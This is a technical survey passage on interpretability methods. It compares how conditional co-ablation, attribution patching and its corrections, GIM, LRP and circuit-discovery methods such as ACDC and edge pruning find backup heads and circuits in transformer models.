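### Scoring heads with the name-movers removed

Gong and colleagues generalized the discovery of the backups into a procedure called conditional co-ablation, which ranks components by how much the effect of ablating them grows once a given set has been removed. Here the researchers use the three name-movers as that set and score the other 141 heads. They ablate heads by setting their outputs to zero, and record the logits of all 50,257 tokens at the final position of 96 prompts.

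The size of a change v in the logits is its variance under the intact model's probabilities pᵢ, averaged over prompts:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ.

The score uses neither the right answer nor any list of backups. With 48 prompts, the whole scan takes about six seconds on one GPU.

All the prompts here share one template, and the intact margin is 2.57. Removing the three name-movers lowers it only to 2.29. The direct contributions to the margin change much more:

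| Heads | Intact | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution roughly triples. The other 133 heads shift by slightly more in total, 1.16 compared with 1.11, so the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation. The 133 include the negative name-movers that Wang and colleagues found to weaken.

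Joint ablation also reveals the redundancy if the ablated set includes both the name-movers and the backups. Ablating the three name-movers together has an effect of 0.28, close to the sum of their separate effects, 0.30, so a test on the name-movers alone would suggest no redundancy. Ablating the name-movers and backups together has an effect of 1.30, whereas their separate effects add up to 0.67.

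### How well the ranking recovers the backups

Gong and colleagues measure recovery by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. They computed effects with exact ablation, attribution patching and GradDrop. GradDrop, from Kramár and colleagues, repeats attribution patching once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. They scored each method on the intact model, on the model without name-movers, and on the difference between the two.

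| Way of computing effects | Intact | Name-movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The figure of 0.941 is for conditional co-ablation. Scoring heads in the damaged model alone brings only part of the gain, because heads with large effects in both the damaged and intact models still rank high. Subtracting each head's score in the intact model removes these heads from the top of the ranking. Gradient estimates that also compare the two models do nearly as well as exact ablation, so most of the improvement comes from the comparison rather than from exact ablation.

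A ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still have many errors at the top. In this one, the first eight heads include four of the eight backups, and the first twenty include about six.

The labels could also favour the method, since Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of labels from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little directly. Five heads qualified, three of them documented backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered this set with an ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

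The intact model contains other signs of the backups. Ranking heads by co-activation, or how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name-movers, gives 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gives 0.96. Neither method ablates anything, but the first requires knowing which heads are the name-movers and the second requires knowing what a name-mover does. Some of the co-activation score's success comes from depth. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, and when only heads in those layers are ranked, co-activation drops to 0.776 while conditional co-ablation still gives 0.909. The 0.665 in the table is thus the best result for an intact-state attribution score, and other single-pass evidence can do much better.

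The result does not hold when other heads are removed. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. Recovery averaged 0.40 when these sets were removed. Recovery therefore depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged.

Normalisation does not explain it either. Holding every normalisation factor at its intact value raised recovery from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 81% of the growth in their effects, while the average growth for the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had been adding noise to the ranking, even though it produces a good part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in ordinary text.

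### Freezing, completion and knockout

Gong and colleagues ran three further tests, each on the top eight heads from a given ranking, because finding the labelled heads does not show that they repair the damage.

In the freezing experiment, they removed the name-movers but held the eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. If those heads normally make up for the loss by changing their output, the margin should fall further than it does without freezing.

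Completion tests whether adding the eight heads to a circuit makes it respond to the loss of the name-movers as the full model does. Let r(C) be the drop in margin when circuit C loses the name-movers, with all heads outside C already ablated. The gap |r(full model) − r(C)| is 0.47 before any heads are added.

In the knockout test, they compared the margin after removing the name-movers and the eight heads with the margin after removing the name-movers and the documented backups.

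| Eight heads chosen by | Freezing: extra loss | Completion: gap | Knockout: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Effect with name-movers removed | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation with name-movers | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

A large freezing loss or a small completion gap is weak evidence that a method has found the backup heads. GradDrop's eight heads include none of them, yet freezing those eight causes a loss of 1.36, and adding them reduces the completion gap about as much as adding the documented backups does. Ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model gives the smallest gap, but freezing the heads it selects causes almost no loss.

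Conditional co-ablation comes closest in the knockout test, but its lead over random heads is modest. Removing the documented backups along with the name-movers lowers the average margin by only about 1.0 more than removing the name-movers alone, so a typical miss of 0.99 is large. The method's lead is clearer in the full output probabilities. Their divergence from the documented knockout is 0.17 for its heads and 0.47 for random ones, where 0 would mean identical outputs.

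### Head-by-head results

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the same circuit by noising and denoising, using 1,000 pairs of ordinary and ABC prompts. Their measure of interaction, the noising effect minus the denoising effect, differs in a regular way between groups of heads. These are some of the larger examples:

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
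| 9.6 | Name-mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.48 | +0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 | +0.54 | +0.54 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name-mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

Noising understates the importance of even the strongest name-mover, 9.9, which falls from first to twelfth among the 144 heads. The four backups that resemble name-movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. One round of denoising therefore places these four near the top without removing any name-mover.

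Denoising fails on the early heads. Restoring a single duplicate-token or induction head in an ABC run has almost no effect, because the prompt has no repeated name to detect. Denoising places only 5.5 of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while noising places all nine there.

The negative interactions of the backups might suggest that the name-movers mask the backups' effects. If so, those effects should grow once the name-movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by patching all three name-movers with values from ABC prompts and remeasuring each backup's total effect on the margin.

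| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect, name-movers present | Effect, name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name-mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name-mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name-mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name-mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 9.7 | Writes negatively | +0.34 | +0.36 |
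| 11.2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name-movers hardly change when the name-movers are removed. Head 11.2 changes the most, harming the task in the intact model but helping once the name-movers are gone. A head's interaction with the rest of the network is a poor guide to its interaction with the name-movers. Head 10.10 has a clear negative interaction overall but almost none with the name-movers, and head 10.2 shows the reverse.

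### Why the two accounts differ

These results agree with the recovery of the backups by conditional co-ablation on the direction of the group average, but not on which heads respond. In the table, the average effect of ablating a backup rises from 0.06 to 0.19 when the name-movers are removed. Gong and colleagues report a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 on their own prompts. Head 11.2 alone accounts for more than half of the total increase in the table.

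One possible reason is the replacement value. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, so a removed name-mover writes nothing. A head patched from an ABC prompt can still write an unrelated name, and later heads may respond differently to a wrong name than to no name. Gong and colleagues also tried replacing heads with averages, values from other prompts and random values, and recovery stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. But they derived all three replacements from ordinary task prompts, in which a name repeats, so this check does not cover the ABC case.

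The choice between direct and total effects also matters. Wang and colleagues selected the backups by direct effect. A backup may write the right name more strongly after the knockout while a later head cancels the increase, which would leave the backup's total effect unchanged. The two measures agree for one head, 10.6. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and its total effect in the table also rises.

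The two teams also measure different outputs, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the margin between the two names, while conditional co-ablation responds to changes anywhere in the vocabulary. For each documented backup, less than 1% of the effect measured by conditional co-ablation lies along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore rank high by changing the probabilities of other words while its effect on the margin stays the same.

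Finally, the eight backups are a mixed group with an arbitrary boundary, and ROC-AUC gives each of them equal weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating every head outside the labelled circuit lowers the margin by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been ablated. Some heads counted as wrong answers in the recovery test may well take part in the compensation.

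### Other mechanisms and other models

Backup heads are documented only for this task in GPT-2 small. This is enough to prove that a trained model can contain heads that have little effect when the model is intact and a substantial effect after other heads are removed, but not to estimate how common such heads are. The four repetitions behind the 0.941 figure use different prompts but the same model and the same eight labelled heads.

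To test their score against more than the labels, Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time after a removal and used the extra loss to measure how much repair each head had done. They removed four groups of heads in GPT-2 small (name-movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads), each with three forms of prompt. The rank correlation between their score and this measure was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even for the name-movers, it was +0.204.

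They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on sequences of random tokens that repeat once. A model can predict the second copy with induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by some score, and measured how much worse the model predicted the second copy. When they used conditional co-ablation to choose the ten, the loss was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they chose them at random, depending on the model.

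Single-pass scores did about as well as conditional co-ablation. After averaging within model families, the loss was 6.7 times the random level for conditional co-ablation, 6.6 times for attribution patching and 6.9 times for GradDrop. Single ablation averaged only 4.2 times but beat conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. The test gives credit for any head that matters for repeated sequences once the strongest induction heads are removed. That includes heads that already mattered in the intact model, which ordinary attribution can find without a second round.

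## How gradient scores compare with exact interventions

When researchers check the estimates from attribution patching and other gradient methods against exact ablation or patching, agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none at all. Some of the shortfall can be repaired without a second round of scoring. How much depends on which of three faults is responsible:

- **Approximation error:** the gradient estimate differs from the effect of an exact patch to the same component.
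- **Saturation:** the component is contributing, but whatever it feeds is already at its limit, so the gradient is close to zero. If other active components would hold it at that limit, ablating the component alone changes nothing either.
- **Dormancy:** the component contributes nothing while another is in place, so even a perfectly accurate score for the intact network is close to zero.

### Agreement varies with the model and the task

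Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting it, and patched the output of each layer's attention. The rank correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.97 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.10 for π0.5, which is no better than chance. The estimates for π0.5 were least accurate when the instruction's direction was reversed. In several layers, the estimate was close to zero while the exact effect was strongly negative. Excluding the reversed instructions raised the correlation to only 0.25.

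In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model has four heads and an MLP in each of its four layers, or only 20 components to rank. The gradient score was the average size of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, and the exact score was the drop in accuracy after mean ablation. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 over nine training runs for reversal and 0.27 over ten runs for sorting. The sorting runs differed only in their random seed, yet their correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.64.

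On the sorting task, the gradient ranked many heads in layer 1 too high and many in layer 3 too low, counting layers from 0. Ye calls the overrated components "gradient bloats". Ablating one of them lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points, or 14 times as much, but this ratio compares a whole group with a single member. Across the ten runs, 35 heads met Ye's criterion, an average of 3.5 per run. If the joint ablation covered all of those in each run, additive effects would predict a loss of about 11 points. The actual loss was about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

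Ye concludes that gradients overvalue redundant components. The sorting results also support another explanation, that gradient scores identified heads that matter as a group and single ablation missed them. On sorting, jointly removing the two components that gradients most overrated relative to single ablation lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. On reversal, the drops were 10.1 and 36.4 points, so the gradient ranking was misleading there. A low correlation between gradient scores and single ablation therefore doesn't show which is wrong.

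These results are weak evidence about attribution patching in particular. A gradient with respect to the weights measures how the loss would respond to a small change in them, and Ye does not multiply it by any change in activation. The models are also tiny, and the results vary so much between runs that the average for sorting is a poor guide to any one model.

Sometimes the correlation is low for a simpler reason, such as a blocked gradient or a score that measures a different effect from patching. In *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), the code cut the gradient's path at every layer. The gradient scores for 1,600 heads correlated only 0.36 with exact patching, and the 20 top-scoring heads had 48% of the effect of the true top 20. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate answers, the quick-to-compute score measures a component's direct effect on the final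 rating, while patching measures its total effect. Across six comparisons, the score's rank correlation with exact patching never exceeded 0.3 and was negative in three. In one of them, the last MLPs had the largest direct effects and the first layers had the largest total effects.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with its alternatives, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They focused on components that attribution patching ranks far too low, because a follow-up check with exact patches catches those it ranks too high. They found two causes of the low rankings.

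Gradient scores can miss large effects when attention is saturated. An attention head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. With two positions and a score difference of 6, one position gets a weight of 0.9975, and the softmax is almost flat at that point. If a patch changes the difference to −6, that weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues' query-key fix recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

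The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. GradDrop disrupts the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It is still a single-pass method because all of its backward passes start from the same clean run.

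Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other methods tested, such as patching random groups of components. The query-key fix greatly reduced the number of underrated queries and keys. GradDrop recovered a few badly underrated neurons on single prompts but helped less on averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

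Neither repair guarantees that every important component has been found, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in their example) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A significance test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the ranking missed. The check never removes the components that were set aside, so it cannot rule out backups that take effect only when those components are removed.

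### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a more general correction. Write a for a component's activation, d for the change that a patch makes to it and M for the output. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M · d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder.

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, so the second term measures how the slope changes along the direction of the patch. Adding the second term removes the largest part of the error when d is small. A program can compute this term without building H. It differentiates the dot product of the gradient and d to get the vector Hd, known as a Hessian-vector product, then takes the dot product of d and Hd to get dᵀHd.

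The same term gives a reliability score,

R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M · d|),

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. When R is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate itself. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide d into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K².

The saturated curve 1 − e^(−5x) from earlier illustrates each version. Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.993, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.034. The reliability score is 2.5, which clearly indicates that this estimate is unreliable. One correction raises the estimate only to 0.118, because the slope and curvature are both small at x = 1. Five steps raise it to 0.867. The method can therefore handle saturation in a single component, provided the steps reach the steep part of the curve.

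Zhang and Wang tested the method on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for attention heads. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
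| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps nearly eliminate the error on IOI in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual prompts, where a random token replaces one word, the error is still about half the range after five steps. Integrated gradients did about as well as five steps on most of the smaller models, but Zhang and Wang estimate that running it on the larger ones would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

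Most of the error in gradient scores comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them worse.

On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction, whereas an exact patch takes one forward run and leaves no approximation error, so exact patching is the better choice for a short list of doubtful heads.

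*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses the fact that many of attribution patching's errors on any one prompt have the same sign. The method patches a small sample of components exactly, finds the median error and shifts every unmeasured estimate by that amount. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

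A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts. On factual completion, a correction learned from a few prompts reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same approach raised the error by 52%, so a correction learned on some prompts can make estimates worse on others.

### Accurate scores still omit interactions

When a researcher patches two components u and v together, the Taylor expansion gains another term,

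d_uᵀ H_uv d_v,

where H_uv contains the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the slope for u changes as v changes. This is the second-order part of the interaction between u and v. Zhang and Wang omit it because it does not affect scores for single components, and computing it for every pair would take a number of Hessian-vector products that grows with the square of the number of components. Their corrected scores therefore approach each component's ordinary effect, which contains no interactions with other components.

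*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses a variant of integrated gradients that has the same limit. The paper abandons attribution patching because the loss gradient becomes small and noisy once training has converged. Its variant moves one component from its average to its actual value while holding the others fixed, and adds up the gradient along the way. The completeness property makes this sum equal to the effect of mean-ablating the component, apart from numerical error. For min(1, a + b) with a baseline of zero, the score for a is 0, compared with ½ when a and b move together. Moving the components together is better at detecting redundancy but gives a worse estimate of the effect of ablating a single component.

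### Redundancy inside an attention head

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of saturation within a single attention head. Suppose the head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. When the first position's score is ablated, the softmax shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0.

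The gradient fails for the same reason. Let sₖ be the weight on position k and gₖ the rate at which the output responds to that weight. The gradient for the score of position j is

sⱼ (gⱼ − Σ sₖgₖ).

The sum is the weighted average of the responses. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same response, that response equals the average, and the gradient is zero. The error also affects every earlier component that helped produce the attention scores.

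GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the model's forward run unchanged and alters the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 in the example above, doubling the temperature more than triples the gradient for the first position.
2. It treats the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant, so that rescaling cannot hide a lost contribution.
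3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed values, to share the credit between them.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six text datasets. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring tokens cumulatively and averaged the resulting fall in the output, as a fraction of its original value. For Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no questions, this fall was 0.69 with GIM, 0.20 with integrated gradients and 0.18 with a plain gradient multiplied by the input. For internal components, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in the middle and late ones. The temperature change sometimes made explanations of Qwen-2.5-1.5B worse, and Edin and colleagues could not establish why. They also caution that this change alters the gradient in other ways, so the improvement may not come from undoing the redistribution.

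Zhang and Wang found that GIM predicted the effects of single-head patching less accurately than ordinary attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. This is compatible with Edin and colleagues' result. If ablating either of two redundant attention scores alone has no effect, a method that credits both should disagree with single ablation. Edin and colleagues' test removes many tokens together, so crediting redundant parts can improve a method's score. GIM therefore addresses saturation but introduces some approximation error.

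### When the output itself is saturated

The output under study can also be at its limit. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored attention heads in four small language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. The score was the rise in the model's loss after mean ablation of a head, so it had no gradient error. Measuring the loss on the final-answer tokens leaves almost no signal for ranking the heads, because the loss there was only between 0.00009 and 0.0036. The model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning by then and only has to copy it.

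Mishra then pruned each model by removing the lowest-scoring heads, which were 40 and 44 of the 336 heads in the two 1.5-billion-parameter models. In those models, pruning by the answer-token scores left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than pruning by scores for the reasoning tokens. In the two 7-billion-parameter models, it left accuracy 20.5 points lower in one and 1.1 points higher in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Scoring a different output fixes this kind of saturation without a second round.

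Scores for single neurons had a different problem. In one of the smaller models, the median effect of ablating a neuron was about a quarter of the level that Mishra attributes to rounding noise. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

For 50 such groups, Mishra also compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. Measurement error could also contribute, since each sum combines 100 effects, most of them below the noise level. Either way, better estimates of single-neuron effects would not have predicted the effect of removing the group.

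### Different scores for the same function

Single-pass methods can also produce artefacts of their own. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and passes it backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. One version for transformers, AttnLRP, splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. Take x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, whose product is 24:

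| Order of calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same in both rows, and setting any one input to 0 lowers the output by 24. The scores differ only because of the grouping.

You et al. found the same effect in a trained network. They built two image classifiers with the same weights but grouped the matrix products in attention differently, using a simplified attention without softmax so that both groupings give the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated appreciably with the effect of removing one pixel at a time. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing pixels. A method can therefore score equivalent networks consistently and still disagree with exact interventions.

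GIM's third modification uses the same equal split, so its scores for a product of three factors also depend on how the factors are grouped. Ablation avoids this problem because it uses only the function's outputs.

### Dormancy remains

The corrections address different faults and vary widely in cost.

| Correction | Fault it addresses | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key fix | Saturation of one attention score | Less than two forward runs in total |
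| GradDrop | Approximation error from cancelling paths | One backward pass per layer |
| Hessian-vector correction in K steps | Approximation error from curvature | About 2K backward passes per component |
| Median shift | Approximation error that components share | A sample of exact patches |
| GIM | Saturation from redundant attention scores | A modified backward pass |
| Removing a set and scoring again | Saturation and dormancy, if the set is well chosen | About two runs per candidate |

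None of the single-pass corrections in the table targets dormancy, and GradDrop did little better than ordinary attribution patching at finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Edin and colleagues argue that attribution should leave dormant components out. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him, both are responsible. But even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, cancer was not a cause of his actual death. By this reasoning, a redundant component deserves credit if it is already contributing, but not if it starts contributing only after an ablation.

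That is a sound rule for explaining what the intact network did. It is less useful for pruning, because a component with no role in the intact network may become essential once another is removed. Neither accurate single effects nor GIM's scores would identify such components.

The mixed second derivatives could reveal some dormant components without removing anything. In the earlier gate q + (1 − q) · b, the gradient and single ablation both miss b, but the mixed derivative is −1, so the interaction term has a size of 1, which is the whole joint effect. If q falls smoothly as the primary components weaken, one Hessian-vector product in the direction that removes them gives this term for every other component. The analyst must still know which components to treat as primary, and the overshoot in Pythia-410M suggests that local curvature can poorly predict the effect of a large change. The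 method also cannot find a backup that outputs nothing in the intact state, such as b = 1 − a in the earlier example, because d_b is zero there, which makes the interaction term zero.

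## One-step scoring against step-by-step search for circuits

Unlike a ranking made on the intact network, a search that removes connections as it goes can detect a backup once the backup starts to contribute. Researchers have compared the two methods on the same models and tasks and reached different conclusions about which works better, partly because they measure success differently and partly because the methods differ in more than whether they repeat the scoring.

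### The methods of 2023 and 2024

These methods usually score connections between components, called edges. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each later component reads a sum of all the earlier outputs, and each term in that sum counts as one edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Patching an edge changes what one component receives directly from another, without changing what the sender passes directly to other components.

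ACDC, the greedy search from 2023, works back from the output and tests one edge at a time, with all earlier removals still in place. Write G for the full model, H for the circuit so far and H′ for that circuit without the edge under test. The edge stays out if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where τ is a set threshold and every removed edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt.

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, averaged over prompts. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. One search runs the whole set of prompts through the model about once per edge, and each new threshold requires a new search.

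Edge attribution patching replaces all those runs with one estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from component u to component v as

| (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂L/∂(input of v) |.

The input of v is a sum, so the gradient with respect to it is the same for every edge that enters v, and one backward pass gives the gradients needed to score every edge in the network. The method averages the scores over prompts and keeps the top k edges. It takes two forward runs and one backward run per pair of prompts, and changing k gives circuits of any size from the same ranking. Syed and colleagues describe the compute ACDC needs as growing exponentially with the number of components. This overstates the difference between the two methods, because ACDC tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the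 square of the number of components.

The estimate cannot use KL divergence from the intact model as L. This divergence reaches its minimum at the intact model, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues instead use task measures such as the logit difference.

Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients in 2024, with the aim, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), of finding more faithful circuits. Their variant replaces the single gradient with an average over m blends of the clean and corrupted inputs:

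(u_corrupted − u_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), with the i-th gradient taken at blend i/m.

The cost rises to m backward passes. Like ordinary integrated gradients, the method is single-pass.

Edge pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), learns a mask with one weight per edge. It minimises D(G‖H) while requiring the circuit to leave out at least a chosen share of the edges. During training it draws the weights from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, which makes the final choice of edges nearly clear-cut. The paper criticises edge attribution patching for scoring each edge without considering whether other edges are present. It also argues that ACDC's greedy search cannot handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters.

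| Method | State of the other edges during scoring | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | All intact | Two forward runs, one backward |
| Integrated-gradient variant | All computed from the same blended input | m backward runs |
| ACDC | Earlier removals in place | About one forward run per edge, for each threshold |
| Edge pruning | All weighted by the current mask | One training run for each circuit size |

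### Agreement with hand-found circuits

The 2023 comparisons used circuits that people had found by hand as the ground truth, and used ROC-AUC to measure how well a method separated the edges in those circuits from the rest. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with mask learning and a one-step gradient ranking on five such circuits. ACDC did best on three, including those for IOI and Greater-Than, the task of completing a year range. In one Greater-Than run, it selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified.

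The result depended heavily on the settings. On IOI, ACDC did worse when it optimised the logit difference instead of KL divergence. On the Docstring task, where a small model predicts the next argument name in Python documentation, it did well with the task's own measure. In the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau calls ACDC's results relatively poor compared with those of mask learning. He credits it mainly with the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and test it against known circuits.

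Syed and colleagues then found that edge attribution patching beat ACDC on two of three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring), even though it only uses gradients to estimate the effects of the patches that ACDC carries out. ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. Accurate estimates don't explain the gradient method's success, since on Docstring the estimated effects of single edges accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The worst errors came from edges leaving the token embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect this is because a blend of two embeddings is unlike any input the model normally receives.

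The same paper also has evidence for adding a step-by-step stage. On Docstring, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept recovered the circuit better than attribution patching alone. But ACDC adds both exact measurement and repeated removal, so the improvement could come from either or both.

Hand-found circuits are also a doubtful standard for scoring other methods. Conmy and colleagues warn that their IOI circuit, which has 1,041 edges, probably includes unnecessary edges and omits important ones. A method that finds a real edge missing from the hand-found circuit gets a lower score for it.

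A method's overlap with the reference circuit also depends on the corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. With ABC prompts, one of those heads, 5.5, ranks second. A method can therefore lose much of its overlap simply because its prompts differ from those used to find the reference circuit.

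### Networks with a known answer

InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, uses small transformers whose circuits are known by design, so it doesn't rely on reference circuits that researchers found by hand. ACDC did better than edge attribution patching on this benchmark, whereas Syed and colleagues had found the reverse.

Repeated scoring has little to correct in the benchmark's programs, even though that result appears to favor step-by-step search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs from the benchmark's repository, and in 99 of them the interaction never reached 0.00001. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. The interaction appears only when an operation combines a component's output with something else that the corrupted input changes, for example when the operation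 compares two counts.

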